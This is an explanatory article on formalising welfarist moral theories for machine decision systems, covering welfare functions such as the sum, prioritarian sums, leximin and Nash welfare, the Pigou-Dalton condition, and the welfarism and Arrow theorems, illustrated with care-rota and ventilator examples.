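# Formalising welfarist moral theories for machine decision systems

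## What is a welfarist moral theory, and what must be specified to formalise one?

A welfarist moral theory ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the individuals in them, meaning how well their lives or situations go for them. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Jeremy Bentham set it out in the eighteenth century, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth, and twentieth-century economists gave it and its rivals mathematical form. Economists use "utility" to mean a number that represents either a person's welfare or the strength of their preferences. These can differ, since people sometimes want what is bad for them.

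The economist Amartya Sen defined welfarism in *Equality of What?* (1979) as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. On this view, two outcomes are equally good if every person has the same utility in both, even if only one of them came about through a broken promise or a theft.

### The three parts of utilitarianism

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) divided utilitarianism into three claims. Consequentialism is the claim that one should choose actions by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism is the claim that welfare alone determines how good those states are. The third, which they called sum-ranking, is the claim that one should combine different people's welfare by adding it up.

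Sen and Williams described each part of utilitarianism as a way of discarding information. Welfarism reduces everything that is true of *n* people to a list of *n* numbers, one for each person's welfare. Adding the numbers gives a single total and loses any record of who has what, or how unequally. Consequentialism then judges acts, rules and institutions on the same narrow basis, so who did what to whom matters only through its effect on the total. They meant this as a criticism, and wrote that persons count in utilitarianism about as much as individual petrol tanks count in a study of national petrol consumption. A programmer might instead find the passage useful as a short list of inputs.

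Most rival welfarist theories keep consequentialism and welfarism but replace the simple sum of utilities with another rule. An example from Sen shows how much this can change the result. Person A, who has a disability, gets half as much utility as person B from any given income. For illustration, suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, A's utility is the square root of A's income, and B's is twice the square root of B's. The sum is largest when A gets 20 and B gets 80, so A receives less income despite already getting less utility from any given amount. Maximising the utility of the worst-off person reverses the split, giving A 80 and B 20, which leaves both with a utility of about 8.9. A prioritarian, for whom a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, would choose a split between these two. Sen noted that the example requires A to gain less from an extra unit of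 income as well as to be worse off overall, which is not always true of disability.

Rule utilitarians change the consequentialist part instead. They hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results, even when another act would do more good in a particular case. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* gives the example of an innocent prisoner whom the public believes guilty. If releasing the prisoner will set off deadly riots, a direct utilitarian has to favour punishment, while a rule utilitarian can argue that a society with rules of justice is happier in the long run, even counting the riots. A theory that gives up welfarism no longer belongs to the family. G. E. Moore, for instance, counted beauty and knowledge as good in addition to pleasure.

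Definitions of welfarism vary a little. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, uses "pure welfarism" only for theories on which nothing but people's levels of welfare matters, and calls theories "impure" if they add a concern for how welfare is distributed. Sen uses the term more loosely, to include any function of the list of utilities. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, likewise describes welfarism as utilitarianism without the sum-ranking. Formal work generally follows this looser usage, under which prioritarianism is clearly welfarist.

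### What a complete version must state

Three claims leave too much unspecified for anyone to write a program from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry identifies eleven claims in classic utilitarianism. Most pairs of these are logically independent, so a theorist can accept one and reject the other. Formalising a welfarist theory requires filling six gaps.

A formal welfarist theory must specify whose welfare counts. Utilitarians traditionally include everyone an act affects, and according to Broome, nearly all modern utilitarians include animals too. In a program, the beings whose welfare counts are the set that the loop runs over, so any being left out has zero weight, even if the designers believed in impartiality.

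A formal welfarist theory must also specify how to measure welfare. Hedonists measure pleasure minus pain, preference theorists measure how far people get what they want, and others list goods such as friendship and health. The choice matters in ordinary cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers to drink what is in a glass because they believe it is beer, but it is acid, so satisfying their preference would harm them. The programmer must specify which sensor reading, survey answer or click will stand in for a person's welfare, and on what scale.

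When philosophers argue about utilitarianism, they argue most about how to combine the welfare numbers. This step is usually the shortest piece of code: a sum, a minimum, or a weighted sum.

A formal theory must also specify how to compare options that lead to populations of different sizes. Broome imagines a tax reform for families that would cause extra people to be born and leave everyone else exactly as well off as before. The reform is an improvement under a theory that maximises total welfare if the new people's welfare is positive, and under one that maximises average welfare if their welfare is above the average. Yet nobody has become better off in either case, and Broome argues that every method of aggregation has some version of this problem. A programmer has to decide whether the list of utilities may vary in length between options and, if so, what the function should return when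 it does.

The fifth gap is uncertainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident that kills the teenager. Alice acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly, if actual consequences determine rightness, but she acted rightly if likely consequences do. A machine has to act before the outcome is known, so its programmer needs probabilities, a source for them, and a rule for using them.

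Last, a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine which acts are permissible. Maximisers permit only the best available option, or any of those tied for best. Satisficers permit any option that is good enough. Scalar utilitarians say only which acts are better than others, and by how much, without classing any as right or wrong. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues use the term "rightness" function for a formula that takes the available options and returns the permissible ones. In code, the choice is between returning the top-scoring option, returning every option above a threshold, and giving the scores to a person.

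### Notation and expected utility

Number the individuals from 1 to *n*, and let *x* and *y* stand for options. As long as nothing is uncertain, each option leads to exactly one outcome and the same letter can serve for both. Then:

- *uᵢ(x)* is the utility of individual *i* in option *x*.
- *u(x)* = (*u₁(x)*, …, *uₙ(x)*) is the list of everyone's utilities in *x*.
- *x* ≽ *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*; *x* ≻ *y* means that *x* is better.
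- *W* is a welfare function, a formula that turns the list into one score. The utilitarian one is *W(u(x))* = *u₁(x)* + … + *uₙ(x)*, and *x* ≽ *y* exactly when *x* has at least as high a score as *y*.

Sen's definition can now be stated exactly: whether *x* ≽ *y* depends only on the lists *u(x)* and *u(y)*. Unlike a welfare function, an aggregation rule takes a whole profile, meaning everyone's utilities over all the options, and returns one overall ranking of those options.

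When an act could turn out in several ways, the usual tool is expected utility. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. For a single person:

- Act *a* gives utility 10 with probability one half and 0 otherwise: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Act *b* gives utility 4 for certain: 1 × 4 = 4.

Someone who maximises expected utility chooses *a*, although half the time *a* will turn out worse than *b* would have.

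The instruction "maximise the minimum" is incomplete when outcomes depend on chance, because it leaves open whether to average over outcomes before or after finding the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 10 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 5. A utilitarian gets a total of 10 whether they add or average first. For someone who cares only about the worst-off, the order matters. Averaging first gives the worst-off person 5, but looking at each outcome first gives them 0 whichever way the coin lands.

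### Stating, proving and building

It is easy to run together three different achievements, all of which go by the name of formalising a theory.

One way to formalise a theory is to state it exactly, so that every admissible input has a definite output. Such a definition can omit any method for working out the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry notes that an aggregation rule, on the standard definition, is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and that different sets of instructions could produce the same mapping. A table with a row for every possible input would be an adequate definition, even if nobody could fill it in.

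Proving things about a theory is a further step, which an example from voting illustrates. Suppose three people vote between two alternatives and no one abstains. There are eight possible combinations of votes and three possible results for each (one alternative, the other, or a tie), which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that exactly one of them, majority rule, meets four conditions: it gives a result for every combination of votes, treats the voters alike, treats the alternatives alike, and responds to changes of vote in the right direction, so that a single switch is enough to break a tie. Many theorems about welfare likewise identify which formulas satisfy a set of conditions. Whether to accept the conditions is a moral question that the proof does not answer.

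Building a system that acts on the theory requires measurements of welfare, predictions of each act's consequences, and an answer in time to act, none of which a definition or theorem supplies. Fisher and colleagues, reporting on a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, therefore treated formalisation as a challenge for philosophers and implementation as one for computer scientists and roboticists. Engineers can also prove results, such as that a program's reasoning conforms to its specification, but that proof would hold even if the specification were morally terrible.

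### A standard of rightness and a procedure for deciding

A standard of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. Critics often complain that utilitarians would have to calculate every consequence of every act for everyone, forever, and the usual reply is that this mistakes the standard for a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with golfers, who need not calculate forces before they swing even though physical laws govern the ball's flight. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should consult the principle of utility before every choice. People miscalculate, and calculating takes time, so deciding by utilitarian calculation will often be wrong by the utilitarian standard itself.

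The distinction also applies to machines. A dispatch system that always sends the nearest free ambulance may, on most nights, do just what a utilitarian would want without storing any numbers for people's welfare. Another system might add up estimated welfare before every dispatch and do worse because its estimates are poor. Whether a machine's source code contains a sum of utilities therefore doesn't prove whether the machine acts rightly by utilitarian standards.

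A designer can still use the standard to choose which procedure to install, but this has an awkward consequence. Broome considers someone who was right to adopt the rule of keeping promises, and who then keeps a promise when breaking it would have done more good. Direct utilitarians have to say that this person was right to adopt the rule but wrong to follow it in this case. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules, but thinks it can be problematic to do that and leave rules out of the standard. Rule utilitarians avoid this mismatch, but they sometimes call an act right when a better one was available.

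Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, doubts that a machine's moral standard can be separated from its decision procedure. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Because the reward is both what the system pursues and its guide to choosing acts, Roff concludes that the system is akin to a utilitarian who judges each act by the pleasure it brings. Part of the case rests on the familiar objection that rule utilitarianism collapses into act-by-act calculation whenever breaking a rule would do more good. That objection seems not to apply here, since it concerns people who put rules into the standard, and a designer can keep a standard that assesses acts directly while putting rules only into the procedure. A designer can also use a reward during training and then run the trained system without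 it. Roff's worry is much stronger for a system that searches for the highest-scoring act every time it acts, because the formula is then both standard and procedure, and a mistake in it can directly affect what the machine does.

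## Which formulas turn individual welfare into a verdict?

Suppose that a home-care service with three clients must choose one of three weekly rotas. It has estimated how well each client would do under each rota, on a scale from 0 to 10:

- A = (9, 9, 1)
- B = (6, 6, 5)
- C = (8, 7, 3)

Clients one and two do best under rota A, and client three does best under rota B. Which rota is best overall depends on which of the common welfare functions is used.

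| Formula | Calculation | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *u₁* + *u₂* + *u₃* | 19 | 17 | 18 | A |
| Prioritarian sum (square roots) | √*u₁* + √*u₂* + √*u₃* | 7.00 | 7.14 | 7.21 | C |
| Maximin | lowest utility | 1 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Leximin | lowest, then next lowest, and so on | 1, 9, 9 | 5, 6, 6 | 3, 7, 8 | B |
| Rank-weighted sum | 3 × lowest + 2 × middle + 1 × highest | 30 | 33 | 31 | B |
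| Nash welfare | *u₁* × *u₂* × *u₃* | 81 | 180 | 168 | B |

### The sum and the Pigou-Dalton condition

Utilitarians sum welfare because they hold that a unit of it is worth the same whoever receives it. Switching from B to A raises the sum by 2, since clients one and two each gain 3 units and client three loses 4.

The usual objection to summing utilities is that the sum ignores how they are distributed. Endriss (2018) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that the sum ranks an outcome with utilities of 101 and 0 above one where both people have 50.

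Economists make this complaint precise with the Pigou-Dalton condition, which Adler traces to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. The condition applies when welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with none lost and no one else affected. If the transfer narrows the gap between the two, the new outcome must be better. In symbols, where *uᵢ* > *uⱼ*, moving an amount *d* from *i* to *j* must be an improvement whenever 0 < *d* < *uᵢ* − *uⱼ*. The two people may change places, as long as they end up closer together.

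Moving 3 units from client one to client three turns A into (6, 9, 4). The sum is still 19, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of square roots rises from 7.00 to 7.45, the product from 81 to 216, and the minimum from 1 to 4. Maximin still fails the strict condition, because a transfer that turns (9, 5, 1) into (7, 7, 1) leaves the lowest utility at 1. Leximin passes because the second-lowest utility rises from 5 to 7. Prioritarian sums also pass, as do rank-weighted sums whose weights fall strictly from the lowest rank to the highest. Nash welfare passes as long as everyone is above zero. If anyone is at zero, a transfer between other people leaves the product at zero.

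Utilitarians often reply that the sum already favours a fairly even division of money, because an extra pound usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. That is a good reply about money, but not about the rotas, whose numbers already measure welfare. For the rotas, a utilitarian has to say that equal gains in welfare are equally good, whoever receives them. Another reply concerns risk, which creates problems for formulas that meet the Pigou-Dalton condition but not for the sum.

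### Giving priority to the worse off

A prioritarian score is *W(u)* = *g(u₁)* + … + *g(uₙ)*, where *g* is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Each extra unit of welfare therefore raises the score, but by less the better off the person already is. If *g* is the square root, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the score and going from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. C scores higher than A because client three's gain from 1 to 3 adds 0.73, while the other two clients' losses subtract 0.53.

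Prioritarianism is a family of rankings, and different choices of *g* can give different verdicts, so calling a system prioritarian without stating *g* leaves most hard cases open. Derek Parfit made the view famous in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent must choose between a city, where a sick child can get treatment, and a suburb that would suit a healthy child better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the healthy and sick children welfare levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The sum is higher for the suburb, but a prioritarian is supposed to be able to favour the city. Adding square roots still puts the suburb ahead, by 8.00 to 7.63, and so does multiplying the two levels, by 225 to 200. The city comes out ahead only with a function as steep as *g(u)* = −1/*u*, and then only just (−0.150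 against −0.151).

Part of the case for the prioritarian form is a theorem that, among welfarist rankings, only prioritarian sums satisfy the Pigou-Dalton condition, separability and continuity together. Separability means that the ranking of options doesn't depend on the welfare of people whom the choice doesn't affect. Continuity means that tiny changes in welfare cannot reverse a strict ranking. Parfit explained the idea behind separability by comparing badly-off people to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a badly-off person matters more because of how low that person's welfare is, whether or not others are better off.

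Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a rival to utilitarianism at all. If we define a new welfare measure as *g* of the old one, prioritarianism simply ranks outcomes by the sum of the new numbers. Prioritarians answer that a measure of welfare has to be plausible in its own right, before anyone chooses a formula for combining it. If the difference between 1 and 2 really is the same size as the difference between 8 and 9, relabelling the scale doesn't change that. The dispute matters for anyone writing code because a wellbeing score may already give extra weight to gains at the low end, depending on how its designers built the questionnaire, and taking square roots of such a score would give priority to the worse off twice.

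A program can also produce a prioritarian ranking by subtracting a measure of inequality from total welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any continuous welfarist ranking that meets the Pigou-Dalton condition is equivalent to one of this form. A designer who objects to inequality itself could therefore end up with the same ranking as one who cares only about how badly off people are.

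### Maximin, leximin and weights by rank

Maximin sets *W(u)* = min(*u₁*, …, *uₙ*), on the rationale that the worst-off person has the strongest claim. Economists associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. It treats (1, 9, 9) and (1, 1, 1) as equally good. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

Neither rule gives any weight to large gains for many people if the worst-off person loses anything as a result. Both rank an outcome in which all three clients have 1.01 above rota A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pill that could either cure a group of people of a serious chronic illness or keep the headaches of Darsh, who is slightly worse off than they are, from getting slightly more severe. Under leximin, Darsh should get the pill, even if the group has thousands of members. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions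 and Health Policy*, makes the same point with a leaky transfer, in which a better-off person loses some welfare and a worse-off person receives only a fraction of it. Leximin ranks the transfer as an improvement, however small the fraction, if the giver still ends up above the receiver's starting point.

Rawls's defenders can reply that he proposed the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for a doctor deciding between patients. That seems fair to Rawls, but it is little help to someone programming a care service. A designer who finds the extreme cases unacceptable can instead use a sharply curved *g*. Adler describes prioritarianism as lying between the sum and leximin, so the designer can get closer to leximin without ruling out every trade-off.

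A rank-weighted sum orders people from worst off to best off and computes *k₁* × lowest + *k₂* × second lowest + … + *kₙ* × highest, with each weight smaller than the one before. Economists call this a generalised Gini formula. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends the moral idea behind it, that a person's good weighs more because that person is worse off than others, whatever their absolute level.

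This formula violates separability, so the welfare of people unaffected by a choice can change the verdict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a choice takes Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, and doesn't affect a remote third person, Rick. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, the change is an improvement if Rick is at 70 (the score goes from 390 to 392) but makes things worse if Rick is at 10 (from 230 to 228). A service using this formula would therefore need to know about people its decision cannot affect. On Buchak's view, this dependence is correct because relative position is what matters.

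No set of strictly falling rank weights puts rota C first. The average of A and B, listed from lowest to highest, is (3, 7.5, 7.5). This is C with half a unit moved from the best-off client to the middle one, so it scores higher than C. But its score is the average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of them must score higher than C.

### Nash welfare

Nash welfare, named after John Nash's theory of bargaining, is the product *W(u)* = *u₁* × … × *uₙ*. The formula compares proportional gains and losses, so doubling one person's utility exactly offsets halving another's. When everyone's utility is above zero, the product is highest wherever the sum of logarithms is highest, so Nash welfare is also a prioritarian sum with *g(u)* = log *u*.

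The product has an advantage over the sum when nobody knows whether two people's scales have the same units. If client three's numbers were all ten times larger, each of the three products would also be ten times larger, so B would still have the highest product, but the option with the highest sum would change from A to B.

Moving the zero can change which option has the highest product, even though the clients are no better or worse off. If the rota scale is renumbered to run from 10 to 20, the products for A, B and C become 3,971, 3,840 and 3,978, so C is best. If it runs from 20 to 30, they become 17,661, 16,900 and 17,388, so A is best. The first renumbering also switches the best option under the sum of square roots from C to A. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that, in the family of formulas in the next part, only Nash welfare is unaffected by individual changes of scale,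 and only the sum is unaffected by individual changes of zero.

Bargaining theorists reply that zero has a natural place, which is what each party would get if they failed to agree. For the care service, that might be each client's welfare with no visits. This fixes the zero but brings in a moral commitment. A client with attentive relatives would do fairly well without visits, so a given level of welfare would count as a smaller gain for that client, and the product would direct more care to that client. Researchers sometimes choose the zero for convenience instead. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), which simulates policymakers deciding whom to treat, scales the estimated utilities up to a minimum of 1 before applying Nash welfare.

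### One parameter from the sum to the minimum

A single formula connects the sum, Nash welfare and maximin:

*W(u)* = (*u₁*^(1−α) + … + *uₙ*^(1−α)) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

One family of formulas scores an outcome by adding up *uᵢ*^(1 − α)/(1 − α), where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility. At α = 1, where this would divide by zero, the score is log *u₁* + … + log *uₙ*. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. Setting it to 0 gives the sum of utilities, ½ gives the same ranking as adding their square roots, 1 gives Nash welfare, and letting it grow without limit gives maximin. Above α = 1, the powers shrink as utility grows, so dividing by the negative number 1 − α ensures that higher scores are still better. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) instead writes the family as (Σ*uᵢ*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is 1 − α.

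For the rotas, A is best when α is below about 0.28, C is best from there to about 0.74, and B is best above that. Every member of the family with a finite α above 0 meets the Pigou-Dalton condition strictly for positive utilities. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the two ends, α = 0 and infinite α, meet it only weakly.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, used the family to work out how many questions a language model should ask before it produces something for a user. Questions are a nuisance, but the model's guesses suit people with common tastes best. They took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and treated each question as cancelling 0.3 of a correct guess. The best number of questions was 4 at α = 0, 9 at α = 5, and all 10 at α = 10.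 In their theoretical model, a question lowers a user's utility as much as a wrong guess does, so asking everything leaves every user with a utility of zero. As aversion to inequality (α) increases in that model, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall back to zero.

### Letting the situation set the aversion to inequality

In all these formulas the designer fixes the aversion to inequality once, but in hospitals it changes with the circumstances. In normal times doctors often treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster, crisis guidelines tell them to treat those most likely to survive. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) built a welfare function that moves towards the sum as overall welfare falls and towards maximin as it rises.

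Simply switching formulas at a threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and the only ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. The rule is to maximise the average when welfare is below 0.4 and the minimum otherwise. Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, for an average of 0.55, but this is above 0.4, so the rule requires maximising the minimum. Maximising the minimum gives it to the weaker patient, for a minimum of 0.2, but this is below 0.4, so the rule requires maximising the average.

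Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the welfare level that sets the formula to equal the level that comes out of it. In their simplest version, with utilities between 0 and 1, welfare *v* has to satisfy

*v* = (1 − *v*) × mean + *v* × minimum

and solving for *v* gives mean / (1 + mean − minimum). Divide the rota numbers by 10 and the scores for A, B and C are 0.41, 0.53 and 0.46, so B is best. Divide them by 100 instead, as if all three clients were in a desperate state, and A is best. No member of the one-parameter family can do this, because multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes its ranking.

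They then applied the function to a population of stronger and weaker patients, with the same survival chances and a limited stock of ventilators. With enough ventilators for half of all patients, the best policy treats the weaker patients first if they make up less than 18.75% of the population, and the stronger ones first otherwise. With enough for only a fifth, the threshold is 15%. Greater scarcity therefore moves the best policy towards saving the most lives, as the crisis guidelines do.

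The central result is a theorem, not a finding about what doctors or patients want. Its key axiom is that if an unequal outcome is better than a perfectly equal one, it stays better when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion. This axiom and four more standard conditions yield exactly the functions that become more utilitarian as welfare falls. The paper includes real examples of both this pattern and its opposite. When Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, staff first evacuated patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997, by contrast, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. Echenique and colleagues prove a companion theorem for the opposite pattern, so the mathematics can describe either policy precisely.

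The simple version also violates separability. On the scale where B was best, adding a fourth client whose welfare is 0.05 under every rota makes the minimum the same for all three rotas. Only the mean can then distinguish them, so A becomes best.

### What people call a fair compromise

Contractualists hold that the right arrangement is one that everyone concerned could agree to, and some use the Nash product to represent such an agreement. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgements better fit this product or the utilitarian sum.

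The researchers asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. Each proposal gave each group a benefit of 1, 51 or 101 units, such as dollars off a medical visit or days off a waiting time, and participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, (1, 101, 101) has the largest sum, at 203 against 153 for (51, 51, 51), which has the largest product. With these values, the researchers found only 162 such conflicts among 19,657 possible scenarios, and they tested 18 of the conflicts in four contexts. Some participants saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, some a three-dimensional box whose volume represented the product, some both, and some only the numbers.

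With the area chart, 165 of 216 responses matched the product and 26 matched the sum. With numbers alone, 116 matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Random guessing would have put each at about 72, so participants were actively avoiding the sum's choice, even when looking at a chart that displayed it. The product also matched more responses than maximin or a sum with a penalty for inequality, where their choices differed. At two settings of the penalty, the product and the penalised sum always made the same choice, so the experiment can't show that people are doing anything like multiplication.

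The result is good evidence against the plain sum as an account of what people mean by "compromise". It is weaker evidence about what they think is morally best, because the word suggests something all sides could accept. The zero point matters here too. A benefit of 1 is almost nothing, so the proposal with the highest sum often left one group with next to no benefit. If 100 is added to every number in the example above, the unequal proposal also has the higher product, about 4.08 million to 3.44 million. Participants without charts may also have struggled with the task, since only 56 of 132 responses picked the best option even when both formulas ranked it first.

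How often the choice of formula matters depends heavily on the data. When Moore and colleagues drew benefits at random from 1 to 101, the sum and the product gave different verdicts in about 17% of scenarios. The verdicts differed in only about 1.5% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday dilemmas and the values bearing on them, and in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Moore and colleagues also put the scenarios to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and its choices favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people's did. Yet when both formulas gave the same best proposal, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance in three of the four conditions, so its apparent preference for the product may not have come from weighing the groups' benefits as people did.

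## What must be known about people's welfare before it can be added?

Renumbering a welfare scale can change which rota a formula ranks best, even though no client's life has changed. Such a formula may depend on a feature of the numbers rather than of the clients' welfare. Economists working in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking, have worked out which comparisons of welfare each formula relies on. In several cases they have proved that only one formula fits a given set of comparisons. Their work starts with a theorem about why anyone would rank outcomes by lists of utilities.

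### The welfarism theorem

Take an aggregation rule for a fixed group of people and at least three options, and suppose it meets three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking for every possible profile of utilities.
- **Binary independence:** if everyone's utilities in *x* and *y* are the same in two profiles, the rule ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both, whatever happens to the other options.
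- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is equally well off in *x* and *y*, the rule ranks them as equally good.

Then a single ranking of lists of utilities settles every case. For any profile and any options *x* and *y*, *x* ≽ *y* exactly when the list *u(x)* ranks at least as high as the list *u(y)*. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, trace the theorem to a 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, where it is implicit, and to Peter Hammond, who stated it in 1979.

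*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) gives the full proof, which replaces one option at a time. Suppose *x* and *y* have the lists *p* and *q* in one profile, and *z* and *w* have the same two lists in another. We want to show that the rule ranks *z* against *w* in the second profile as it ranks *x* against *y* in the first. Let *t* be a further option.

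1. Take a profile in which *x* and *t* both have list *p*, and *y* has *q*. By binary independence, *x* ranks against *y* as it did originally. By Pareto indifference, *t* is exactly as good as *x*, so *t* ranks against *y* in the same way.
2. Take a profile in which *t* has *p*, and *y* and *w* both have *q*. By the same two conditions, *t* ranks against *w* as it did against *y*.
3. Take a profile in which *t* and *z* both have *p*, and *w* has *q*. Now *z* ranks against *w* in that way too, and binary independence carries the result over to the profile we wanted.

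Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule applies to each of these invented profiles. The third option matters most when *z* is *y* and *w* is *x*, so the two options have traded lists, because it must hold one list while the other is moved.

Each condition excludes something a designer might want. Unrestricted domain excludes rules that work only for plausible profiles. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that it also limits how we may describe the options. We cannot describe one option as giving a person "an adequate life" and another as giving them "an inadequate life", because the rule must also handle profiles in which that person does better in the second. Binary independence excludes any rule that uses other options to interpret the utilities of the two being compared, such as one that first rescales each client's utilities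 so that their worst rota scores 0 and their best scores 1.

Pareto indifference is the main moral assumption. It excludes promises, rights and natural beauty as reasons for preferring one outcome to another, except where they affect somebody's welfare. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, give a companion theorem showing that this condition alone makes the ranking within any one profile depend only on the lists. A service that ranks its rotas once, from one set of estimates, is therefore already welfarist if it accepts Pareto indifference. Binary independence adds only that the ranking of lists must stay the same from one profile to the next.

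Blackorby and Bossert defend Pareto indifference with an argument from the philosopher Robert Goodin. If one outcome is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise we might recommend "empty gestures" that help nobody and may harm some people. A critic can answer that keeping a promise to someone who will never know is not an empty gesture. Blackorby and colleagues would respond by broadening the account of welfare to include autonomy, liberty, understanding and good relationships, so that fewer valuable things are left out of it.

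That defence depends on what the numbers measure. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that the same mathematics applies when the inputs are indicators such as life expectancy or the opportunities open to each person, rather than utilities. With life expectancy as the input, Pareto indifference implies that two outcomes are equally good if everyone lives equally long in both, even if people are miserable in only one of them. An engineer who uses a narrow proxy for welfare can't justify Pareto indifference with the arguments of philosophers who had a much wider measure in mind.

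The theorem leaves open which ranking of lists to use, and even allows one on which less welfare is better. To narrow the choice, economists add anonymity and a Pareto principle. Anonymity means that swapping people's utilities doesn't change how a list ranks. Weak Pareto requires that an outcome be better if everyone is better off in it. Strong Pareto requires this even if only one person is better off, as long as nobody is worse off.

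### Information invariance

"Tuesday was twice as warm as Monday" can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, so it isn't a fact about the weather. "The temperature rose more on Tuesday than on Monday" is true on both scales or on neither. Social choice theorists apply the same test to welfare. They specify which rescalings of the utilities leave the facts about welfare unchanged, then require a rule for ranking options to give the same ranking after any such rescaling. They call this requirement information invariance. The more rescalings they allow, the fewer facts about welfare a rule can use.

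| What we can compare between people | Allowed rescalings (*a* > 0) | A fact about the rotas that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A different increasing function for each person | Client one does better under A than under B |
| Gains and losses | *uᵢ* becomes *a* × *uᵢ* + *bᵢ* | Moving from B to A costs client three more than it gains client one |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Client three is the worst off under A |
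| Levels, gains and losses | *uᵢ* becomes *a* × *uᵢ* + *b* | Both of the last two |
| All of these, and ratios to a fixed zero | *uᵢ* becomes *a* × *uᵢ* | Under A, client one has nine times client three's utility |

To see what each formula depends on, we can rescale the three rotas, A = (9, 9, 1), B = (6, 6, 5) and C = (8, 7, 3), and apply the formulas again. Each cell gives the best rota.

| Formula | Original numbers | Client three plus 10 | Client three times 10 | Square root of everyone's numbers |
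|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A | B | C |
| Prioritarian sum (square roots) | C | A | B | B |
| Maximin and leximin | B | A | A | B |
| Rank-weighted sum (3, 2, 1) | B | A | B | B |
| Nash welfare | B | A | B | B |

Adding 10 to client three's utilities raises all three sums by 10, so A still has the highest sum. Every other formula now ranks A first, because client three looks like the best-off client under every rota. Multiplying client three's utilities by 10 gives B the highest sum, and B still has the highest Nash welfare. Taking the square root of everyone's utilities keeps the order of all nine levels but changes the gaps between them, and only the results for the sum and the prioritarian sum change. If a rescaling changes a formula's result, the formula must depend on information that the rescaling destroyed. The formula may depend on that information even if its result stays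 the same, as the rank-weighted sum does in the last two columns.

### No comparisons between people

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that knowing only how each person ranks the options is not enough. With at least three options, the only rules for combining these rankings that meet unrestricted domain, binary independence and weak Pareto are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's strict preferences always prevail.

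The proof is short for two people if we assume welfarism. The list (7, 3) is better than (5, 5) for the first person and worse for the second. An allowed rescaling can keep each person's 5 fixed while moving the 7 to any number above 5 and the 3 to any number below 5. So every list that gives the first person more than 5 and the second person less than 5 must rank the same way against (5, 5). These lists can't all be equally as good as (5, 5), because (8, 4) is better than (7, 3) for both people. Either they are all better than (5, 5), and the ranking follows the first person's welfare, or they are all worse, and it follows the second's. Further rescalings can move (5, 5) anywhere, so the ranking follows the same person's welfare whenever the two conflict.

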